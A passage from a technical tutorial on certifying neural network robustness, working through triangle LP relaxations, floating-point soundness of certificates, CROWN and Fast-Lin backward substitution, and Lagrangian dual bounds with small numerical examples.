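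| How the verifier bounds z4 | Interval for z4 | Final step | Upper bound on y4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | [−2, −1/2] | Exact | 0 |
| Two LPs | [−9/4, 1/2] | LP | 1/2 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−5/2, 2] | LP | 4/3 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−5/2, 2] | Interval arithmetic | 2 |

If the margin of this larger network were c − y4, the last column would list the required values of c. The second row is LP-ALL. The third row has the form of LP-LAST, but LP-LAST would use Wong and Kolter's intervals instead of the arithmetic ones.

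The third row shows that solving the final LP exactly does not make up for a loose interval. The LP's constraints imply z4 ≤ 1/2, but the upper line was drawn using the bound z4 ≤ 2, so its height at z4 = 1/2 is still 4/3.

LP-ALL's remaining error comes entirely from the first layer. That layer's two triangles raise the upper bound on z4 from −1/2 to 1/2. The ReLU removes the half of this error below zero, and the other half reaches y4. A third layer's weights would multiply the error, and the resulting bounds would determine that layer's triangles. Salman and colleagues list this recursion as one source of looseness in the relaxation and expect it to be a particular problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

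### When numerical error invalidates a certificate

The hand calculations above use exact fractions. LP solvers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and stop when the constraints and optimality conditions hold to within a small tolerance. The result is therefore approximate and may be a tighter bound than the LP justifies.

Any point that satisfies the constraints has a margin at or above the LP's minimum, so a solver that stops at such a point slightly too early reports a value that is too high. A certificate needs a lower bound. If the solver reports 10⁻⁷ when the true minimum is −10⁻⁷, the verifier certifies the network without a valid proof. An error in step 3 can do more damage. If a neuron's pre-activation can reach 10⁻⁸ but the solver reports u = −10⁻⁸, the verifier fixes the neuron as always off and excludes real behaviour of the network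 from every later LP.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such failures can occur in practice. They studied MIPVerify, an exact verifier built on the commercial MILP solver Gurobi, using networks trained on MNIST and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For some images, MIPVerify certified that no adversarial input existed, but they found a permitted image that the network misclassified when run. They also constructed networks for which CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, produced false certificates.

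Jia and Rinard searched for images whose true worst-case margin was barely positive, so their results do not measure how often ordinary certificates are wrong. Hoen and Gleixner (2024) provide some evidence on ordinary use in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, where they rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, and found that the overwhelming majority were correct. On numerically difficult problems, the errors typically affected only a handful of the cases in a search. Their test problems came from general optimisation, so the error rate for neural networks could differ.

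For a well-scaled LP, rounding is thus unlikely to change the sign of a bound of 0.3, but it could change the sign of a bound of 10⁻⁶. Exact verifiers need similar care. Hoen and Gleixner note that commercial MILP solvers by default accept a relative gap between 0.0001% and 0.01% when they declare a solution optimal.

### Checking the solver's answer separately

The proof that the example's margin is at least c − 5/2 added three inequalities, each with a multiplier of 1. An LP solver can return such multipliers, called a dual solution, along with its answer. A separate program can then use them to check the proof without repeating the search.

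The solver's multipliers will usually be slightly wrong, but a checker can repair the resulting bound. Suppose the solver returns 0.99 in place of 1 for the inequality y3 ≥ z3. The combination then becomes

c − y1 − y2 + y3 ≥ c − x1 − 2 + 0.99(x1 − 1/2) + 0.01·y3 = c − 2.495 − 0.01·x1 + 0.01·y3.

The terms in x1 and y3 should have cancelled. Ignoring them would give c − 2.495, which is above the true optimum of the LP. The checker instead substitutes the worst permitted values, x1 = 1 and y3 = 0, and gets c − 2.505. This bound is valid, though slightly weaker than c − 2.5.

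The same repair works for any LP. Write the problem as minimising g·v subject to Av ≥ b, where each variable vᵢ lies between known bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. (An equation counts as two inequalities.) For any multipliers λ ≥ 0, let r = g − Aᵀλ be the part of the objective that fails to cancel. Then

g·v = λ·(Av) + r·v ≥ λ·b + Σᵢ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

Hoen and Gleixner use this technique and call it safe bounding. They point out that its quality depends on the bounds of the variables, and that an infinite bound can make the result minus infinity. A verification LP avoids that problem because the box bounds every input and the intervals bound every neuron. Salman and colleagues note that working with multipliers also lets the solver stop at any time and still provide a valid lower bound.

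The checker must not introduce rounding errors. It can use exact fractions or directed rounding, which always rounds a lower bound down. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) gives a short program that uses directed rounding for LPs. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider class of convex problems and subtracts a penalty that also covers the rounding of the problem's data.

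If the repaired bound is too weak, other options take more computation. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) raises the precision of the arithmetic. It proves that, for a fixed basis (the set of variables that determines a corner of the feasible region), the error in the values used to test optimality shrinks at least in proportion to the rounding unit. Hoen and Gleixner use an LP solver with exact rational arithmetic as their last resort, because it is prohibitively slow on all but small problems.

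Some neural network verifiers already produce proofs of this kind. They add the constraint that the margin is at most 0 and look for multipliers that combine all the constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the example with c = 3, the three triangle inequalities give a margin of at least 1/2, so the contradiction is 1/2 ≤ 0. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector, after Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that one exists whenever linear constraints have no solution.

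*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes an exact verifier that records a Farkas vector for each case it closes. The checker only visits the cases and forms linear combinations, without division, which makes it more numerically stable. If a case fails the check, the user receives a warning, and a solver with sound arithmetic can redo just that case. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses trust in the checker itself by proving the underlying lemma in the theorem prover Imandra.

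For LP-ALL, a complete certificate must also prove the bounds l and u used to build each triangle. Each bound computed by an LP needs its own multipliers, such as the 1/8 and 7/8 that proved z4 ≥ −9/4. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Farkas vectors in this way to prove bounds on individual variables.

### The network that actually runs

An LP certificate, even one checked exactly, applies to a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The choice of precision can also change the result, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

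Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give these examples in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one, and argue that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of is practically sound. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-valued network. Parallel hardware makes the problem harder, because the order of additions may vary between runs.

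One remedy is to prove that rounding never changes the deployed network's margin by more than some δ, and to require an LP bound greater than δ. This δ must hold for every permitted input and every order of operations the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether general-purpose software verifiers can do this. It reports that earlier attempts had mixed results because the tools did not scale to large networks and, in some settings, gave many incorrect answers.

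Changing the deployed network may be easier. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error can be bounded in advance.

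## Getting a faster bound by keeping one lower line per neuron

Most of the triangle LP's cost comes from running a solver twice for every neuron after the first hidden layer. A verifier can do without the solver if it keeps only two lines for each unstable neuron, one above the ReLU and one below it. The upper side of the triangle can stay, while one line through the origin replaces the two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z:

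y ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line αz is valid because it is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. It is valid over every interval, whereas the upper line depends on l and u.

When each neuron has one lower line and one upper line, a verifier can bound the margin by repeated substitution alone. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* reports that modern verifiers do this instead of calling a standard LP solver.

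### Substituting from the margin back to the input

The margin of the example network is c − y1 − y2 + y3. A lower bound has to replace each y with an expression that can only make the margin smaller. Since y1 and y2 have negative coefficients, they get their upper lines, while y3 has a positive coefficient and gets its lower line:

margin ≥ c − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) + αz3.

Substituting the affine equations z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z3 = x1 − 1/2 gives

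margin ≥ c − 2 − α/2 − (1 − α)x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals c − 3 + α/2, so the required constant is 3 − α/2.

A deeper network needs the same two substitutions for each layer. Suppose the verifier has already shown that the margin is at least v·y⁽ᵏ⁾ + t. It starts from the last hidden layer, with v = a and t = a₀, and then works backwards:

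1. Choose a line for each neuron j in layer k. If the neuron is unstable and vⱼ ≥ 0, use the lower line, with slope sⱼ = αⱼ and intercept eⱼ = 0. If it is unstable and vⱼ < 0, use the upper line, with slope sⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) and intercept eⱼ = −lⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ). A stable neuron has slope 1 or 0 and intercept 0.
2. Replace each yⱼ with sⱼzⱼ + eⱼ. The coefficient of zⱼ becomes wⱼ = vⱼsⱼ, and the constant t grows by the sum of the terms vⱼeⱼ.
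3. Replace z⁽ᵏ⁾ with W⁽ᵏ⁾y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. The constant grows by w·b⁽ᵏ⁾, and the new coefficient vector is the transpose of W⁽ᵏ⁾ times w.

When only the input is left, the bound has the form v·x + t. Its minimum over the ℓ∞ box of radius ε around x₀ is

v·x₀ − ε(|v₁| + … + |v_d|) + t,

because each coordinate can move independently to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. For perturbations measured in another ℓp norm, the sum of absolute values becomes the ℓq norm of v, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, prove this closed form for the method they call CROWN.

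Step 1 depends on the sign of the accumulated coefficient vⱼ. Salman and colleagues warn that this sign can differ from the sign of any single weight once the pass has gone through more than one layer. The intercept eⱼ is the triangle's largest vertical error, so every unstable neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the constant by |vⱼ| times that error.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues interpret the backward pass as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for removing variables from a system of linear inequalities. In general, the method combines every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound, so the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. The backward pass avoids this growth because the verifier has only one objective, and the sign of a variable's coefficient determines which of its two lines to use.

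The pass is ordinary arithmetic, so a separate checker can repeat it in exact fractions when a bound is barely positive.

### What the bound costs

A backward pass for one margin multiplies a vector by each weight matrix once, which takes about as much compute as running the network on one input. The upper lines also require an interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron. The verifier finds each interval by running the same backward pass on the neuron's pre-activation instead of the margin, once for l and once for u, starting with the first hidden layer.

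The number of subproblems is therefore the same as in LP-ALL, but each is now a backward pass. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the 209 LPs become 209 passes, which take about 16 million multiplications in total.

Neurons nearer the output need longer passes, so the total work grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues give the time complexity as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers, n neurons in each layer and n outputs.

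A faster option, CROWN-IBP, computes the hidden neurons' intervals with interval arithmetic and uses backward substitution only for the margin. IBP stands for interval bound propagation, another name for interval arithmetic on networks. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) treats CROWN-IBP as one setting of a more general algorithm, where the user chooses how many layers to substitute back through at each point. Substituting back through every preceding layer gives CROWN, and never substituting gives interval arithmetic.

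When Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin, an early method of this kind, they measured how much faster substitution is than solving LPs. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds per image on one CPU core, while a method based on LPs took 20.8 seconds. Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0308, about 9% below the 0.0339 that the LPs certified.

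### Which lower line to keep

Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The vertical gap between the lines is then the same for every z and equals the triangle's largest vertical error. Tang calls this shape a parallelogram relaxation.

Weng and colleagues made the upper and lower lines parallel to reduce computation. With equal slopes, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constant term, so the lower and upper bounds on a neuron share the same coefficients.

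Two other verifiers use the same line, according to Salman and colleagues. One is DeepZ, which Singh and others published in 2018 as a refinement of AI², an earlier system with a looser treatment of ReLUs. DeepZ describes the set of possible values as a zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine map. Parallel lines produce a zonotope because each unstable neuron satisfies y = uz/(u − l) + e, where e can take any value from 0 to the largest vertical error. Each unstable neuron therefore adds one dimension to the box.

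The other is Neurify. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduces it and calls its use of these lines symbolic linear relaxation. Neurify can also go beyond a single backward pass by refining its bounds with linear solvers. Liu and colleagues cite a report that symbolic linear relaxation cuts 59.64% more overapproximation error than the propagation method in ReluVal, an earlier verifier. ReluVal replaces an unstable neuron's expression with constant bounds, while Neurify keeps part of the neuron's dependence on the input.

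CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. Its rule sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2,

where the first term is the area to the left of zero and the second is the area to the right. The expression is linear in α, so its minimum lies at α = 0 or α = 1, depending on which of l² and u² is larger. DeepPoly, which Singh and others published in 2019, uses the same rule for ReLUs.

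The third neuron of the example has the interval [−3/2, 1/2], so CROWN gives it slope 0, while Fast-Lin gives it slope 1/4:

| Lower boundary kept for neuron 3 | Slope α | Area of the relaxed set | Required constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z (triangle LP) | none | 3/8 | 5/2 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | 1/4 | 3/4 | 23/8 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 | 1/2 | 3 |
| y ≥ z alone | 1 | 3/2 | 5/2 |

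Area is a poor guide here, since CROWN's single line gives the smallest area but the worst bound, while y ≥ z gives the largest area and matches the LP. CROWN and Fast-Lin give worse bounds because of their errors at x1 = 1, where both reach their minimum. There z3 = 1/2, and the true output is also 1/2. CROWN's slope of 0 allows y3 = 0, an error of 1/2, and Fast-Lin's slope of 1/4 allows y3 = 1/8, an error of 3/8. These errors are exactly the amounts by which the two methods exceed the LP's 5/2.

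An area rule sets each neuron's line without accounting for what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations* likewise describes lines of minimum area as only locally optimal. Later methods therefore treat the slopes as parameters to optimise.

### Curved bounds and other activation functions

CROWN also covers activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. When the input interval includes zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end of the graph, tangent to the curve at a point to the right of zero, which they find by binary search. They construct the lower line in the same way from the right end.

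Another variant replaces a line with a parabola. For an unstable ReLU, one valid choice is

y ≥ z(z − l)/(u − l),

which meets the ReLU at l, 0 and u. For the example's third neuron, this is y3 ≥ z3(z3 + 3/2)/2, and substitution gives

margin ≥ c − 9/4 − 3·x1/4 + x1²/2.

The minimum is at x1 = 3/4, so the required constant is 81/32, or about 2.53. This is better than what either fixed slope gives, but still above 5/2.

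The parabola is harder to use in deep networks, because substituting one quadratic expression into another raises the degree. Zhang and colleagues apply quadratic bounds only at the last hidden layer. A poor choice of parabolas can make the final minimisation non-convex, so they pair a quadratic bound on one side with a linear bound on the other.

### Following the bounds through a second layer

The two-layer version of the example adds z4 = y1 + y2 − y3 − 2 and y4 = ReLU(z4). To bound z4 from above, the backward pass uses the upper lines of neurons 1 and 2 and the lower line of neuron 3. The resulting bound is 1 − α/2, which is 7/8 for Fast-Lin and 1 for CROWN.

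For the smallest z4, the lines change roles. If neurons 1 and 2 both have lower slope s, then y1 + y2 ≥ 2s·x1, and neuron 3's upper line gives y3 ≤ x1/4 + 1/4. Therefore

z4 ≥ (2s − 1/4)x1 − 9/4.

Fast-Lin uses s = 1/2 and gets a bound of −3. CROWN uses s = 1 when u ≥ |l|, which holds with equality on [−2, 2], and gets −4. An implementation that used s = 0 for ties would get −5/2. The LP's value of −9/4 corresponds to s = 1/8, which neither rule gives.

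The final step bounds y4 from above:

| Method | Interval for z4 | Upper bound on y4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [−2, −1/2] | 0 |
| LP-ALL | [−9/4, 1/2] | 1/2 |
| LP-LAST | [−3, 7/8] | 49/62, about 0.79 |
| Fast-Lin | [−3, 7/8] | 7/8 |
| CROWN | [−4, 1] | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | [−5/2, 2] | 14/9, about 1.56 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−5/2, 2] | 2 |

LP-LAST has the same interval as Fast-Lin because the procedure Weng and colleagues use to compute these intervals coincides, as they found, with Wong and Kolter's. Wong and Kolter derived theirs from the dual of the LP. Solving only the last LP exactly improves the result from 7/8 to 0.79, and LP-ALL's better intervals lower it to 1/2.

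Interval arithmetic has the worst upper bound on z4 but a better lower bound than Fast-Lin or CROWN. Its lower bound uses y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, while the sloping lines allow both outputs to be negative.

### Why none of these methods can beat the triangle LP

For a single neuron with a fixed interval [l, u], the triangle lies inside the region between the fast method's two lines. Both relaxations have the same upper line. Adding α times the triangle inequality y ≥ z to (1 − α) times the inequality y ≥ 0 gives y ≥ αz, so every point in the triangle also satisfies the fast method's lower line.

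Since this holds for every neuron, every feasible point of the triangle LP is also feasible for the two-line problem, so the two-line problem's minimum is no higher than the LP's. Each backward substitution replaces the margin with an expression that is no larger anywhere on the two-line problem's feasible set, so the final bound is at most the LP's optimum.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the fast methods as the triangle LP with some inequalities judiciously dropped. This is literally true of CROWN, which drops either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, but Fast-Lin replaces both with a weighted average.

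The fast methods also compute their own intervals, so the argument has to cover those as well. It proceeds by induction over the layers:

- In the first hidden layer, LP-ALL and the fast method have the same exact intervals.
- Suppose that LP-ALL's intervals lie inside the fast method's intervals in every layer up to layer k. Each of LP-ALL's triangles then lies inside the triangle over the wider interval, which in turn lies inside the fast method's two-line region. If LP-ALL has proved a neuron stable, the same is true of the segment that replaces the triangle.
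- LP-ALL therefore minimises and maximises each pre-activation in layer k + 1 over a smaller set than the fast method does, so its intervals there are also inside the fast method's intervals.

The same comparison at the output shows that LP-ALL's bound on the margin is at least as high as the fast method's. The proof holds however the fast method chooses α, even if the slope differs between neurons. It also covers interval arithmetic, because the rectangle 0 ≤ y ≤ u contains the triangle. The convex parabola used earlier gives no advantage over the LP either, because it lies on or below the ReLU, so any y that satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z is also on or above the parabola.

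Once the lines are fixed, substituting them usually doesn't loosen the bound any further. Suppose we run the input that minimises the final expression forward through the network, giving each neuron the output on the line that the backward pass used. Every inequality in the derivation then holds with equality, so the margin at this point equals the bound.

The point is feasible if each z lies in its interval [l, u], because the lower line cannot be above the upper one there. Each z is guaranteed to lie in its interval when the intervals came from the same procedure with the same lines. If they came from a tighter method, an LP solver might use the constraint l ≤ z ≤ u to get a better bound. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations* states that substitution and the two-line LP give the same bound under mild conditions.

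For ℓ1 perturbations on the same two-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 5.10 with Fast-Lip, 4.47 with the LP-based method, and 3.88 with Fast-Lin. Fast-Lip bounds how quickly the margin can change as the input moves. It does not replace each ReLU with a pair of lines, so the proof does not cover it and its larger radius is not a contradiction.

### A looser interval can improve the bound

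Under CROWN's rule, a looser bound on a neuron can change the slope of its lower line. Suppose the verifier has an upper bound of 2 for the example's third neuron, instead of the exact 1/2. The interval becomes [−3/2, 2], which is still valid. Since 2 is greater than 3/2, CROWN changes the slope from 0 to 1.

The required constant then falls from 3 to 5/2. The looser interval gives a better bound, equal to the LP's optimum. With c = 2.75, the verifier would certify the network with the loose interval but not with the exact one.

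Fast-Lin also improves, but by less. Its slope rises from 1/4 to 2/(7/2) = 4/7, which lowers its required constant from 23/8 to 19/7, or about 2.71. The triangle LP requires 5/2 with either interval.

The upper line of neuron 3 becomes looser, but this bound never uses it because y3 has a positive coefficient in the margin. The interval affects the result only through the choice of α. A verifier that used more computation to replace 2 with 1/2 could therefore lose a certificate it already had.

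The simplest precaution is to keep the old slope as a candidate. The line y ≥ αz is valid over every interval, so the verifier can keep the same α when l and u tighten. With α fixed, narrowing the intervals can't lower the exact minimum over the two-line set, just as it can't lower the minimum of the triangle LP.

The same effect complicates the search for the largest radius ε that a method can certify. Zhang and colleagues use a binary search, recomputing all the intervals for each ε. Every radius with a positive bound is safely certified. But a larger ε widens the intervals and may switch some slopes to better values, so the method may fail at one radius and still succeed at a larger one.

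### No fast method is best on every network

The fast methods all lie on the same side of the triangle LP, but they have no fixed order among themselves. Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(1.5x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − 1.5x), with x in [−1, 1].

The first pre-activation z ranges over [−2, 1], and the second is −z, which ranges over [−1, 2]. The true minimum of f is 0, at x = 1/3. Interval arithmetic finds this minimum because neither output can be negative, and the LP finds it too.

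Fast-Lin gives the neurons slopes 1/3 and 2/3. Its lower bound is z/3 − 2z/3 = −z/3, which reaches −1/3 at z = 1. CROWN gives them slopes 0 and 1, so its lower bound is −z, which reaches −1. If the two slopes were equal, the terms would cancel and the bound would be 0, the exact answer.

Now remove the second neuron and bound ReLU(1.5x − 0.5) alone. CROWN's slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, while Fast-Lin's line z/3 falls to −2/3. The order of the two methods has reversed:

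| Method | Lower bound for both neurons | Lower bound for the first neuron alone | Required constant, example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP | 0 | 0 | 5/2 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fast-Lin | −1/3 | −2/3 | 23/8 |
| CROWN | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Interval arithmetic is the best or tied for best of the fast methods in the first two columns, but not in the third. It does well when the best bound comes from y ≥ 0. Liu and colleagues note a related problem with Neurify's relaxation. Its output range is not always a subset of the range obtained with constant bounds, even though the relaxation is tighter in other respects.

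On trained networks, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN consistently certified larger average radii than Fast-Lin. They used 100 images per network, with a randomly chosen rival class for each image. CROWN's average certified ℓ∞ radius was 21% larger for a four-layer MNIST network (0.00997 against 0.00823) and 26% larger for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network (0.00169 against 0.00134). Across these two networks and three norms, CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

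These averages make CROWN a better default than Fast-Lin for networks like the ones tested, but they don't measure how often Fast-Lin gives the better bound on an individual image. Both methods take little compute, so a verifier can run both and keep the larger lower bound.

Tang applies this idea inside the network. At each layer, the algorithm computes one interval with interval arithmetic and another with backward substitution, then keeps their intersection. In the two-layer example, this would combine CROWN's [−4, 1] with [−5/2, 2] to give [−5/2, 1]. The extra computation never widens the interval at that layer. The result cannot be tighter than LP-ALL's interval, because that interval lies inside both of the others.

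## Bounding through the dual problem and optimising the slopes

Backward substitution gives the example network a required constant of 3 − α/2, where α is the slope of neuron 3's lower line. Setting α = 1 would match the triangle LP's 5/2, but neither CROWN nor Fast-Lin chooses that slope. An optimiser can search for the best slopes in a network with thousands of neurons, where choosing them by eye is impossible. The dual of the triangle LP shows why the optimiser can stop at any time with a valid bound, and how good that bound can become.

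### Multipliers and weak duality

A Lagrange multiplier lets us replace a constraint with a weighted term in the objective. To bound the minimum of f subject to g = 0 from below, choose any number w and minimise f + wg without the constraint. The two objectives are equal wherever g = 0, but the new problem also allows other points, so its minimum can't be higher than the original one. This is called weak duality, and the dual problem is to find the w that gives the highest lower bound.

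In the triangle LP, the affine equations connect the neurons to each other. Give layer k a vector of multipliers w⁽ᵏ⁾ and add w⁽ᵏ⁾·(W⁽ᵏ⁾y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ − z⁽ᵏ⁾) to the margin. Each pre-activation zⱼ now has the coefficient −wⱼ, and each post-activation yⱼ has a coefficient vⱼ. In the last hidden layer v is the vector a from the margin, and in each earlier layer v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is the transpose of W⁽ᵏ⁾ times w⁽ᵏ⁾. Without the equations, we can minimise over each neuron's triangle separately. The resulting bound D(w) is the sum of four parts:

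- the constant a₀
- the terms w⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ for all hidden layers
- the minimum of v⁽⁰⁾·x over the input box
- a term h(vⱼ, wⱼ) for each neuron, equal to the minimum of vⱼyⱼ − wⱼzⱼ over its triangle

A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a corner. The corners (0, 0), (l, 0) and (u, u) give

h(v, w) = min(0, w|l|, (v − w)u).

For a stable neuron, the triangle shrinks to a segment, and h is 0 when w = v if the neuron is always on, or when w = 0 if it is always off.

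Every choice of w gives a valid lower bound on the margin, because multipliers for equations can have either sign. An optimiser can therefore stop as soon as D(w) is positive. D is a minimum of linear functions of w, so it is concave and any local maximum is global.

### The Wong–Kolter backward pass

A verifier still needs to find a good w, preferably without running an LP solver. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) finds one in a single pass from the output to the input. Salman and colleagues show that choosing each neuron's multiplier to maximise that neuron's own term gives the same pass.

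For an unstable neuron, the choice depends on the sign of v:

- If v ≥ 0, the largest possible h is 0. Every w between 0 and v achieves this, so w = αv for any α between 0 and 1.
- If v < 0, w|l| rises with w while (v − w)u falls, so h is largest where they are equal. This gives w = vu/(u − l) and h = −luv/(u − l).

These are the rules for backward substitution, and h is the contribution from the upper line's intercept. Substituting lines and choosing dual multipliers are therefore the same calculation.

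Wong and Kolter derive the dual bound by giving each side of the triangle its own multiplier. When v ≥ 0, the multipliers of the two lower sides sum to v, with αv for y ≥ z and (1 − α)v for y ≥ 0. The slope α is free because v can be split between the two sides in any proportion.

They fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope that Fast-Lin uses, although they could have optimised it. With this choice, w is the same multiple of v whatever the sign of v, so the backward pass is linear. In the example, neuron 3 again gets α = 1/4, and the required constant is 23/8.

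Wong and Kolter also justify their default as the largest α that does not weaken the bound. The formula for h does not support this, because h stays at 0 for every α up to 1. The example contradicts it too, since raising α from 1/4 to 1 improves the required constant from 23/8 to 5/2. Their practical reasons still hold: any α gives a valid bound, and a fixed α keeps the pass simple.

Even without optimised slopes, keeping the relations between layers can make the bounds much tighter. Wong and Kolter tested an untrained network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For ε = 0.05, one output ranged over [1.81, 1.85], and their convex relaxation followed the true output region closely. Interval arithmetic gave [−11.68, 13.47], more than 600 times as wide. The convex relaxation became much weaker as ε grew.

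### Strong duality without Slater's condition

Weak duality allows a gap between the best dual bound and the minimum. A standard theorem shows that a linear program with a finite optimum has no such gap, but the theorem does not cover the curved hulls of functions such as tanh. For general convex problems, the usual way to rule out a gap is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly.

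A relaxed network may have no point at which every relaxed neuron's output lies strictly between the upper and lower sides of its triangle. Salman and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weight 0 and bias −1, for which the verifier uses the loose interval [−1, 1]. Its pre-activation is always −1, where the two sides meet at a corner, so its output must be exactly 0. Splitting a neuron into an on case and an off case can cause the same problem in an earlier layer.

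Theorem 4.1 of Salman and colleagues proves that there is no gap under a different assumption. The lower and upper boundaries of each relaxation must have finite Lipschitz constants, which means that their steepness has a limit. The proof studies what happens when someone shifts the constraints slightly:

1. Shift each affine equation and each boundary by a small amount, and let δ be the overall size of the shifts. A shift in one layer changes the values available to the next layer by at most a fixed multiple of its size, because the weights and the steepness of the boundaries are finite. After all the layers, the minimum margin has fallen by at most Cδ for some constant C.
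2. Consider all combinations of shifts and margins at or above the minimum for those shifts. They form a convex set because the relaxed problem is convex. If p is the unshifted minimum, step 1 places this set on or above the surface p − Cδ, a cone that points upwards with its tip at p.
3. The region below the cone is also convex, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. The region extends under every possible shift, so the hyperplane can't be vertical. Its slopes in the shift directions give multipliers whose dual bound is p.

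Proofs that use Slater's condition need it to exclude a vertical hyperplane, but here the cone excludes such a hyperplane. The theorem holds for both loose and tight intervals, so solving the dual of a given relaxation can recover the relaxation's optimum but never exceed it.

### Taking the dual of the original problem

Relaxing the ReLUs before taking the dual may cause the loss of accuracy. In 2018, Dvijotham and others took the Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem, keeping the exact activation functions. That dual also gives valid lower bounds, and it seems they should be tighter.

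Theorem 4.2 of Salman and colleagues shows that the best bound from the Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem equals the bound from the dual of the optimal layer-wise relaxation. For a ReLU network, that relaxation is the triangle LP with the same intervals, so the Lagrangian dual gives no tighter bound than the triangle LP. They credit Dvijotham and others with the ReLU case and extend the result to other activation functions.

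For a ReLU, the result follows from the formula for h. Dvijotham's dual minimises vy − wz over the true graph, which consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The minimum over each segment occurs at an endpoint. The three endpoints are also the corners of the triangle, so both minimisations give the same h for every v and w.

The general proof uses the convex conjugate, defined for an activation function σ as

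σ*(s) = max over z in [l, u] of sz − σ(z).

The highest line of slope s that never rises above σ is sz − σ*(s), where σ* is the conjugate of σ. A line stays on or below σ exactly when it stays on or below σ's lower envelope, so the two have the same conjugate. For v > 0, the minimum of vσ(z) − wz is −vσ*(w/v), so replacing σ with its lower envelope leaves the minimum unchanged. For v < 0, the same argument applied to −σ shows that σ can be replaced with its upper envelope. Salman and colleagues cite the Fenchel–Moreau theorem for this step. The neurons in a layer must also be non-interactive, so that the minimisation separates into one problem for each neuron.

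In the example's first neuron, v = −1 and the backward pass sets w = −1/2, so the neuron's term is the minimum of −y + z/2. This expression equals −1 at both (z, y) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which are real states of the neuron. The LP's false optimum has z1 = 1 and y1 = 3/2, which is the average of those two states with weights 1/4 and 3/4. No choice of multipliers can give this false point a higher value than both real states. The original problem's dual therefore requires the same constant of 5/2, even though the true requirement is 3/2.

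Together, the two theorems show that the same limit applies to the relaxed problem and both duals. Salman and colleagues list other functions for which this holds, including sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling over disjoint windows. They recommend Dvijotham's dual when the hulls have curved sides, because it can avoid explicit formulas for those hulls and is an unconstrained problem.

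### The best slopes reach the triangle LP

The backward pass uses only the multipliers that its two rules allow, so its best bound might be lower than the dual optimum. A minimax argument shows when the two are equal.

Take a network with one hidden layer. For a given input x, the triangles allow the lowest margin when each neuron with a negative coefficient is on its upper line and each neuron with a positive coefficient outputs max(0, z). The largest value of αz for α in [0, 1] is max(0, z). Let M(x, α) be the margin after lines with slopes α have replaced the ReLUs. The LP's optimum is then

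min over x of (max over α of M(x, α)),

while the best result from a backward pass is

max over α of (min over x of M(x, α)).

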